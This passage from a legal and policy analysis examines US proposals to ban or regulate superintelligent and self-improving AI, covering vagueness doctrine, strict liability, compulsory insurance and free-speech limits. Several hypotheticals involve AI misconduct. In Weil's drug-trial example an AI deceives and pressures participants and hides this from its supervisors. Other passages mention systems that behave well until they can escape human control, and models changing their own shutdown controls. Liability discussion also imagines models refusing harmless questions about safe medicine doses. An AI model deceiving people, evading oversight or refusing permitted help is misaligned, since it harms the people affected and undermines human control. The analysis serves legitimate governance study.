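Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, in which they complained that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits.

The textual point is strong, but the sponsors may not see it as an objection, since they were complaining about exactly those abilities. The point is harder to reconcile with Casar's other remarks. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. A model that can design a new drug can probably also help design a poison, so the list might prohibit some of the systems Casar wants to keep.

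Some critics favour strong regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency. He still wants one and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban that binds only one country. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

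The sponsors' bill would partly address the international problem by requiring the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence elsewhere, although the American ban would not wait for those agreements. Casar replied to those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry works that way. Marcus's complaint about permanence is partly about who has to act later, since a permanent ban lasts until Congress passes a law repealing it, whereas a temporary ban ends by itself.

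Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Banning some useful security tools is a small loss to somebody who believes that, but somebody who thinks the risk is remote will see the ban as doing a lot of harm for little benefit. Better drafting would not settle this disagreement about how likely catastrophe is.

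### "Automate" and "greatly accelerate"

Leading laboratories reported in September 2026 that AI increasingly builds its own next version (Barrett 2026, *AI is now building its own successor*). Anthropic reported that in August AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

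That is enough to "automate" the process only if the word covers automating part of it. In that case, Anthropic probably had a prohibited system in August. If the law means the whole process, nobody has such a system yet, though GovAI reports that some experts expect one within a few years. The sponsors' press release supports the broad reading, but courts give press releases little weight. They usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they read neighbouring words together. Here, "greatly accelerate" suggests automation on a similar scale. A court would therefore have good reason to choose the narrow reading, and the bill would then forbid much less than Reason fears.

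The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would be finished about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because experiments have to wait for computing power.

METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If the causes simply add together, AI alone would have made progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

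A prosecutor would argue that doing two years' work in one is a great acceleration. The defence would respond that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, that AI already helped researchers during the comparison period, and that the figure describes Anthropic, which uses several models, while the bill concerns whether a particular system has the capacity. The court would also want to see the evidence that METR found most informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it from the public report, saying it could help other developers speed up.

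Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the speed-up is either observed or expected. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of anything it had observed from current ones. The filing would be weak evidence that a current model has the forbidden capacity, but much stronger evidence of recklessness if the company then built the next model.

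A regulator could measure acceleration more accurately by randomly assigning research tasks to be done with or without AI. Staff impressions are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial of this type, experienced programmers using the tools of the time took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

### Narrower proposals

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, shared a summary of his proposed Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026, before introducing the bill (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. It would be a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches,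 logging or containment, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. The bill would also require licences and extensive liability insurance.

Logs can show whether a model changed its shutdown controls, so such a change is easier to prove than a capacity. A change to its "core objectives" is much harder to prove, because a trained network has no file that lists its objectives. The words "on their own" raise the same problem as the clerk who approves two hundred payments unread. If an engineer clicks "accept" on every change a model proposes to its successor's training code, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer will disagree about who made the changes.

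In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, to last until "we have better control on the situation". Reason reports that the larger bill uses that term once and never defines it. It usually means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Every leading laboratory now uses AI for some of this work, with people in the loop. The drafter would need a limit somewhere between banning only loops without any people, which would forbid almost nothing today, and banning any contribution by AI, which would stop AI companies from using coding agents. The bill could, for example, limit the share of changes to training code that no person has reviewed. That would be an autonomy cap for AI laboratories, and it too would be weaker if people approved changes without reading them.

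The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938, requires more before a system counts as superintelligent. The AI must meet three conditions, or be easy to modify to meet them: it enables a device or program to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, to match or exceed human performance in most domains, and to potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The first condition comes closest to separating agents from tools, although a question-answering model may "enable" a program to work autonomously once somebody runs it in a loop. The third would exclude an agent that merely saves notes.

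Hawley and Blumenthal also use the definition differently. Their bill would require developers of the largest models to join a federal evaluation programme before deployment, so evaluators would mainly use the definition to decide what to look for. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025.

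In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggested that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This proposal avoids defining superintelligence. The wait would give testers four to six times as long as the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

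An inspector could check compliance with a waiting period by comparing dates, provided the law specified when the period starts. The law would also have to define "much stronger", which brings back the problems of capability scores, but a mistake would delay a developer by some weeks and wouldn't put anyone in prison. Older models could keep helping during the waiting period, so the rule would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

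### One day in a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory finished a much stronger model a month ago and now uses it to develop a successor. The table shows how the Sanders and Casar bill, Khanna's summary and Amodei's waiting period might apply to an ordinary day at the laboratory.

| Time and event | Sanders and Casar | Khanna | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am: the model repairs training code, and an engineer reads and accepts each change | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Probably lawful, because a person decided | Too early by a month or two |
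| 11 am: the model runs 200 experiments and chooses the successor's training recipe, with no review | Same as at 9 am, but better evidence of the trait | Probably self-improvement | Too early |
| 2 pm: an agent rewrites its own scaffolding to run faster | May show the trait of changing its own functions | Depends on whether it touched containment or shutdown controls | Not clearly covered |
| 4 pm: an engineer switches off logging that slows the computers | No offence in itself | Crime | Not covered by the wait |
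| 5 pm: the finance director pays for more computing power | Illegal funding if the model has a listed trait | No offence in itself | Lawful |
| Midnight: the successor's training run passes 10^25 operations | Breaks the pause | Needs a licence | Lawful unless the government blocks it |

The Sanders and Casar bill would ban possessing a model with any listed precursor trait, so what the staff do that day matters mainly as evidence of what the model can do. If the model has such a trait, the laboratory was already breaking the law before the engineer arrived. Otherwise, the staff may have it write as much code as they like. A prosecutor would use the 200 unreviewed experiments to show that the model can automate research. The engineer commits a crime by switching off the logging only under Khanna's proposal, although that act might worry an inspector more than anything else that day.

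The midnight offence is the easiest to prove, because engineers plan the size of a training run in advance and computers record it. It would apply even if people had written all the code.

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the engineer, the finance director and the company's lenders might all have committed the same crime, and the table can't show whom a prosecutor would charge.

### Vague criminal laws

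The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from punishing anyone without due process of law. Courts therefore hold that a criminal statute is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that police and prosecutors can choose their targets at will. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers in the area paid different rates, and nobody could tell where the locality ended. A law against AI that matches or exceeds "human" performance has the same fault if it doesn't specify which humans.

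*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is more useful for the precursors. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. The Court held the clause void for vagueness, but added that laws may normally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

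The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would be hard for a court to apply. A judge would have to imagine a series of future inventions and estimate where they would end, and almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence eventually. The bill would be easier to defend if the six traits were the whole definition rather than examples. "Greatly accelerate" is more defensible because a court can apply it to an existing system using measurements, although lawyers could still argue over whether "capacity" includes what the system might do with better scaffolding.

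Requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can help a loosely worded statute survive a vagueness challenge. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned a law against drugs "substantially similar" to ones already banned, the Court held that prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew about the substance, and that this requirement reduced any problem of vagueness. A recklessness standard gives defendants less protection than a knowledge standard. If the sponsors limited punishment to those who knew that their system had a listed trait, the law would be easier to defend in court, but a company could then benefit from not finding out.

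Courts can also narrow a statute instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court confined a vague law about "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. A court might likewise read "automate" to cover only systems that replace the whole research process.

Khanna's rule against disabling logging would probably survive a vagueness challenge, because an engineer knows what it forbids. "Recursively self-improve" would need a definition before a law could safely make it punishable by prison. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill can be less precise, because courts accept vaguer wording when the penalty is civil.

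### Leaving the definition to an agency

Congress could leave the details to the new department, which could revise them as the technology changed. For forty years *Chevron* (1984) made this easy by requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may consider the agency's view but need not accept it. Courts had already refused to defer to agencies on the meaning of criminal statutes, as the bump-stock case illustrates.

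If the statute left "automate" undefined, the department would therefore no longer control its meaning. A court would choose the best reading, and the department could not replace that reading later because models had improved. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave sensible reasons. For example, the bill could say that a system "greatly accelerates" AI research if it exceeds a score set by department regulation on a test the department specifies. This would also reduce vagueness, since developers could look up the score before training a system.

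Congress must still give the agency a principle to follow when breaking its rules is a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a new drug to the banned list when necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Court thought the specific findings the law required were enough guidance, even if criminal law demands stricter guidance than other fields. A law that required a department to show how a trait threatened human control before listing it would have a similar basis.

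The harder problem is speed, because an ordinary federal regulation often takes a year or more to write. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete tasks about ten times as long by the end of that year, and the threshold will be out of date. The drug law lets the Attorney General list a substance temporarily after 30 days' notice while the full procedure continues, and an AI statute could include a similar provision.

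## Strict liability and compulsory insurance instead of a definition

A legislature that cannot keep a definition of tool-only AI up to date could instead make developers liable for any harm their systems cause, whether or not they were careless, and require them to carry insurance so that they can pay. Developers could build what they like, and courts would not have to decide whether a program acted "on its own". If AI agents do more damage than AI that only gives advice, they would cost more to insure, and firms would sell them only where customers value the autonomy enough to pay the difference.

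Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. US courts already impose it on a few activities that stay dangerous no matter how careful people are. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner pays even if the cage was good. After most other accidents, the victim has to prove that someone was careless.

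### Weil's proposal

Weil proposed extending this rule to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article he first circulated in 2024. He thinks the victim of an AI accident would struggle to prove carelessness, because the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. According to his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law does not treat deciding against building the system as such a precaution.

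He would therefore have courts or legislatures treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that includes using dynamite. American law usually puts an activity in this category if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that Weil reads current law too narrowly. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that a developer was careless to release a model at all.

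Strict liability alone does little about disasters too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system kills a million people, its developer goes bankrupt and most of the families receive little. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for such risks through punitive damages, which are added to ordinary compensation. When a system does limited harm but could easily have done far more, the developer would also pay for the risk of the larger disaster.

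Weil works through an example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). An AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

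The jury's estimate would be rough. Weil expects the jury to hear experts from each side and ask what the developer should have believed when it released the system. He argues in Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, that the awards can be imprecise as long as they are not biased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

Current law is a bigger obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation. It has some precedent in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts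 to make the change, but a statute cannot remove a constitutional limit.

The last part of the proposal is compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. Developers would insure a training run based on the abilities they expect the model to have, and its deployment based on the abilities they measure. A firm could not deploy a system unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. This protects the public from executives who underrate the danger, because an insurer with its own money at stake must also accept the risk.

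The insurance also determines how much of the risk the punitive damages have to cover. Weil told Filan that the largest policies were about $10 billion. US regulators value a life at $10 million, so a policy that size would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by showing that they can buy more insurance. Only harm above the limit would count towards the penalty for a near miss.

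### What a $5 billion firm would pay

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion sells an AI agent that runs the pumps of a city's water supply, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $100 million. If the firm makes an engineer approve every major change, the chance falls to 0.02% and the expected harm to $20 million, but the firm bears $30 million in wages and lost sales. The approval step is worthwhile for the public because it prevents $80 million of expected harm at a cost of $30 million.

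The table shows the firm's expected cost under four rules, assuming that insurers charge exactly the expected loss and lower the premium when the firm adds the approval step.

| Rule | Cost without approval | Cost with approval | Saving | Does the firm add the $30 million step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | No |
| Compulsory cover of $10 billion | $15 million | $3 million | $12 million | No |
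| The same cover and a near-miss penalty | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Compulsory cover of $100 billion | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |

Without insurance, the firm can lose only the $5 billion it has, so its expected loss from a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster is $5 million. Insurance for $10 billion adds a $10 million premium. The remaining $85 billion of harm, with an expected cost of $85 million, would go uncompensated. Insurance for the full $100 billion would cover the rest, but no insurer sells it.

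Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of a smaller failure that reveals the danger, such as flooding one street. The near-miss penalty must then be $1.7 billion for the expected penalty to be $85 million. If the approval step also cuts that chance to 1%, the expected penalty drops to $17 million. The firm then adds the step, which caps the agent's autonomy, without a statute requiring it.

The penalty must be larger when near misses are rarer. In Weil's drug-trial example, the developer pays the expected cost of the catastrophe once. If the water firm paid only $85 million after a near miss, the approval step would save it about $15 million in total, too little for the firm to adopt it. But if the chance of a near miss fell below 1.7%, the necessary penalty would exceed $5 billion, which is more than the firm can pay.

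Ramakrishnan argues that a firm facing bankruptcy may take more care under ordinary negligence law than under strict liability, because taking care can save it from paying anything. In his illustration, a firm with $5 billion in assets risks causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%.

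Under strict liability without insurance, moving from the basic to the advanced programme costs the firm $40 million and saves it only $25 million, so it stays with the basic one. Under negligence law, it might buy the comprehensive programme to persuade a jury that it had been careful. Compulsory insurance weakens this objection to strict liability. With $10 billion of cover, the advanced programme saves the firm $75 million, so the firm would buy it. It still would not buy the comprehensive one, which costs another $150 million and saves $60 million.

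### Disasters without a warning

Nobody could pay damages after human extinction, so Weil's answer depends entirely on smaller accidents happening first. He accepts that the scheme fails if developers and their insurers expect few such accidents. Cohen and colleagues want to ban a kind of system that behaves well until it can escape human control, and such a system might cause no smaller accidents.

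Developers could also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by blocking only the mistakes that lead to lawsuits. To address this, Weil would impose large penalties only where the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which a jury would have to estimate as well.

Even when there is a warning, the penalty can exceed any firm's assets. Weil wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait until research makes the system safer. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected cost of that risk is $80 billion, and a developer worth $5 billion would treat an $80 billion penalty much like a $5 billion one.

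Lawsuits are also slow, so Weil wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first serious accident. Developers would then change their behaviour because they expect to pay for harm. He concedes that liability works badly against foreign developers, state-backed groups that steal models, and governments that take over AI development.

### Proving that the AI caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim must still show that the defendant's system caused the harm. Suppose hackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital. If they used a hosted model, the developer's records may show what they asked it to do. If they downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers, the hospital may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. A jury in a negligence case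 can offset that incentive by counting the choice against the developer, but strict liability has no equivalent.

When victims cannot tell which model harmed them, a statute could help by requiring developers to keep records of hosted use, or by dividing the damages among all developers whose models might have been responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover from its manufacturers according to market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the doses. With AI models, dividing damages this way would make careful developers pay for the carelessness of others, and market shares would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how often people use a model they have downloaded.

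Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. A company that tests its model for hacking ability creates evidence that a victim's lawyer can use to show what the model could do. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse in some cases, because the company could not use the tests to prove it had been careful. He concludes that government or independent experts must have the power to check that developers investigate risks properly, whatever the liability rule. Insurers could do some of this checking by refusing to cover untested models.

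### Deciding which AI the rule covers

The simplest rule would make developers pay for all harm their AI causes, so the law would not need to define an agent. The rule would also cover systems that only answer questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under this rule, the developer would pay for the theft, although the model only tutored a student. A developer might also make its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine, because the developer would pay for every misuse but earn little from the many people the answers help.

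Weil replies that governments should subsidise socially valuable AI directly instead of letting developers impose their risks on others. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by blocking each risky answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no agency could easily manage.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous AI protects the tutor, but the law must then decide which systems are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, and one that can find flaws in simple software. The three differ only in how much harm they are likely to cause, which he argues negligence law already weighs openly. He also notes that courts have usually refused to treat selling a dangerous item,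 such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil's case is stronger for training than for sales, because training the largest models is uncommon when only a few firms can afford it. It may become more common as costs fall.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Everyone involved in creating and hosting such a system would be liable for the full harm, but its users would not. Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases.

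A system that clearly lacks one of the three properties would fall under ordinary liability law. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one kind of work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as general but neither highly autonomous nor highly intelligent, because he defines intelligence as matching human experts at the tasks a model does best.

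To claim the exemption, the developer would have to show that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it is provably safe and controllable, or that it took much less computing power than the largest models. Credible estimates would be enough for the computing-power exemption. For the others, the developer would submit a safety case (a documented argument that the system qualifies) to an agency or an accredited auditor. This is easier to enforce than a ban, because a victim does not have to prove that the system is an agent.

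An exemption for passive AI would bring back the hard cases, because the law would have to define "passive". Aguirre reserves the word for systems with very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without human control, even after modest modification. A hundred-line script can now turn a strong question-answering model into a capable programming agent, so few such models would qualify. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with limited planning ability, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. The exemption would therefore probably not cover the AI systems that give the best advice.

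Mistakes in this kind of definition matter less than they would in a ban. If a court wrongly classed a boiler controller as an agent under a ban, its maker would have to stop selling it. Under strict liability, the maker would pay damages only if the boiler hurt someone, and its insurance premium would be small because boilers rarely hurt anyone. Only an executive, under Aguirre's criminal provisions, might go to prison for misreading the definition.

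A third way to draw the line does not depend on autonomy. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers of certain large models strictly liable for injuries to non-users when the model did something that would be legally wrongful if a person did it. If the landlord's bill-paying agent paid a fraudster, a judge applying such a rule would ask whether a human bookkeeper who did the same would have been negligent. Courts routinely answer such questions, but they would have to decide whether to compare the agent with an average bookkeeper or an excellent one.

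### Nuclear power as a precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Insurers had almost no accident records to work from and offered only $60 million of cover for each reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available insurance and added $500 million of government cover. It also capped liability at the combined amount.

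Congress later replaced most of the government cover with money from the industry. Each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that. After a serious enough accident, operators give up defences such as having been careful, so victims do not have to prove fault. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days.

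Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar scheme for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic events, so victims would not have to work out who in the chain was responsible. Developers would also have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules, as they have done with nuclear power, but does not consider this a substitute for regulation.

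Weil rejects the nuclear model, which caps liability, because it leaves the public to pay for the worst accidents. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but not for AI, because developers still have to discover how. A cap suits a scheme meant mainly to compensate victims, but Weil's is meant mainly to deter harm.

A shared fund would also be harder to finance for AI, because more than ninety reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Five companies would have to contribute about $3 billion each to match the reactor operators' shared fund, and even the full $16 billion would cover less than a sixth of the harm in the water example. The covered activity is also much easier to define for reactors, since each one has a federal licence. A law for AI could likewise require a licence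 for training runs above a set size, but a small model turned into an agent would then fall outside the scheme.

### Insurers' retreat and the bills of 2026

Many insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim involving actual or alleged use of AI, which would leave a firm uninsured for a chatbot as well as an agent. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

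Insurers particularly fear that a flaw in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas a car insurer can rely on most of its customers not crashing on the same day. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can hardly foresee the harms, let alone insure against them.

Other firms have started selling cover specifically for AI. Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and tests. These policies help businesses that worry about an agent's ordinary mistakes, but they are far too small for catastrophes. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even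 $300 million would be only 3% of the $10 billion in the water example.

A law that required $10 billion of cover today might therefore work as a ban on any developer that could not buy the insurance or set aside the capital. Weil accepts this result, because a firm that cannot persuade an insurer may not have a safe product. But insurers may refuse a risk only because they cannot estimate it, and the rule would then favour the richest developers, who can insure themselves. Legislators could start with a smaller sum and raise it as insurers gained experience, though incentives would be weaker in the meantime.

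Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could greatly increase the cost of insuring against injury and so harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), he also warns of a "perfection tax". If a developer programs a system not to crash, any crash can count as a malfunction, so the developer may pay for every failure of a feature that makes the product safer.

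The bills and proposals of 2026 still favour strict liability or insurance for the most advanced AI. Stan reports that Representative Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would require companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, but the published account of Khanna's summary gives no amount. If the duty to insure begins at release, it would not cover a model used only in-house, although the bill would regulate training in other ways.

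The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adapt, would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm. It compares their work to blasting and warns that one failure could cause more harm than any insurer can cover. Legislators would need to define "frontier" and "catastrophic", but not "agent". The bill would apply to a question-answering model that helped somebody make a biological weapon, but not to an agent that emptied one landlord's bank account.

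## Free-speech limits on US rules about AI design

A statute that makes a developer liable whenever its model's answers help a poisoner penalises the developer for the content of those answers. This raises a constitutional problem in the United States, because the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". A court can strike down a law on this ground however carefully the law defines an agent. The amendment binds Congress, the states and their agencies but not private companies, so a developer may forbid its customers to build agents with its model, while Congress might have to justify the same rule in court.

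### The tests

A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A law about conduct normally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and such laws rarely fail, even when they also affect speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York use a public-health law to close a bookshop where prostitution took place. The law was about prostitution, so selling books did not protect the shop.

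Conduct can express a message, as when David O'Brien burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1968. The government wanted to keep the draft running smoothly, which gave it the same reason to punish someone who burned a card without meaning to protest.

If the law does regulate speech, the judge asks whether it singles out speech for its content. *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley* (2001), an appeals-court decision about software for copying DVDs, sets out the standard for each kind of law. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. It survives only if it serves a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means available. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which many laws pass. It must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden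 substantially more speech than necessary.

A ban on protest songs in a park would be content-based, unlike a limit on concert volume, which is content-neutral. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that singles out a topic in its text is content-based even if the legislators' motive was harmless. A statute that barred AI systems from answering questions about nerve agents would therefore probably face strict scrutiny. Part of it might still survive, because courts have refused to protect some instructions, including those for building a bomb.

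A rule requiring official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state film censorship board, allows such a system only with three safeguards. The delay must be short and fixed, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof.

### Code as speech

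As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence to publish it, the paper describing it or his plain-English instructions, though the department later dropped this claim about the paper. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

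The majority reasoned that people write source code, the form of a program that programmers write and edit, partly for other people to read. Cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code can also control a machine, but the judges rejected the idea that even "one drop" of function removes free-speech protection. They also found that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but that deadline no longer applied once they referred it to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

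The panel did not hold that all software is expressive, and remarked that much of it "surely is not". The dissenting judge saw encryption code as a tool for building things, which academics occasionally discuss. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and voted to rehear the case with more judges, but the case became moot before the rehearing. Lawyers still cite the opinion's reasoning, though courts do not have to follow it.

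Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Judges consider what a program does when they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them in a direct and material way. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met this test, because the government had just amended them.

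In *Corley*, film studios sued Eric Corley under a federal law against tools that unlock encrypted films, because he had posted DeCSS, a program that did this for DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, even as the ones and zeros that a machine runs, because experienced programmers can read those too. But it upheld the order to take the program down. It reasoned that a program, unlike a recipe, can act after a single click, without anyone reading it and deciding to follow it. The court treated the law as content-neutral because it targeted DeCSS for its ability to unlock films, much as a law might ban skeleton keys even if some had slogans on them.

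In 2000 the same court decided a case even closer to a tool-only mandate, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold a program called Recurrence that told its users when to buy and sell currency futures, and they told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The regulator wanted the sellers to register as trading advisers, but the sellers objected that the signals were speech. The court sided with the regulator because customers were meant to obey the signals without using their own judgement. It accepted that the same signals might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

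Recurrence did not connect to anyone's trading account, so an interface test would class it as a tool. The court looked instead at how the sellers expected people to use it. A firm that sells an invoice adviser and tells clerks to paste in its commands without reading them might likewise lose the protection an ordinary adviser has. An interface test misses commands that people carry out unread, and a drafter could use the court's approach to close part of that gap by covering products marketed for automatic obedience. This would not cover cases where a clerk stops reading the commands on his own.

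In February 2026, a fourth appeals court gave code narrower protection. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* concerned computer files for printing untraceable plastic pistols. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use." Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts an expressive use of the code. Defense Distributed lost because it argued that all code qualifies, listed its file types without saying what each one did, and declined a chance to give more detail.

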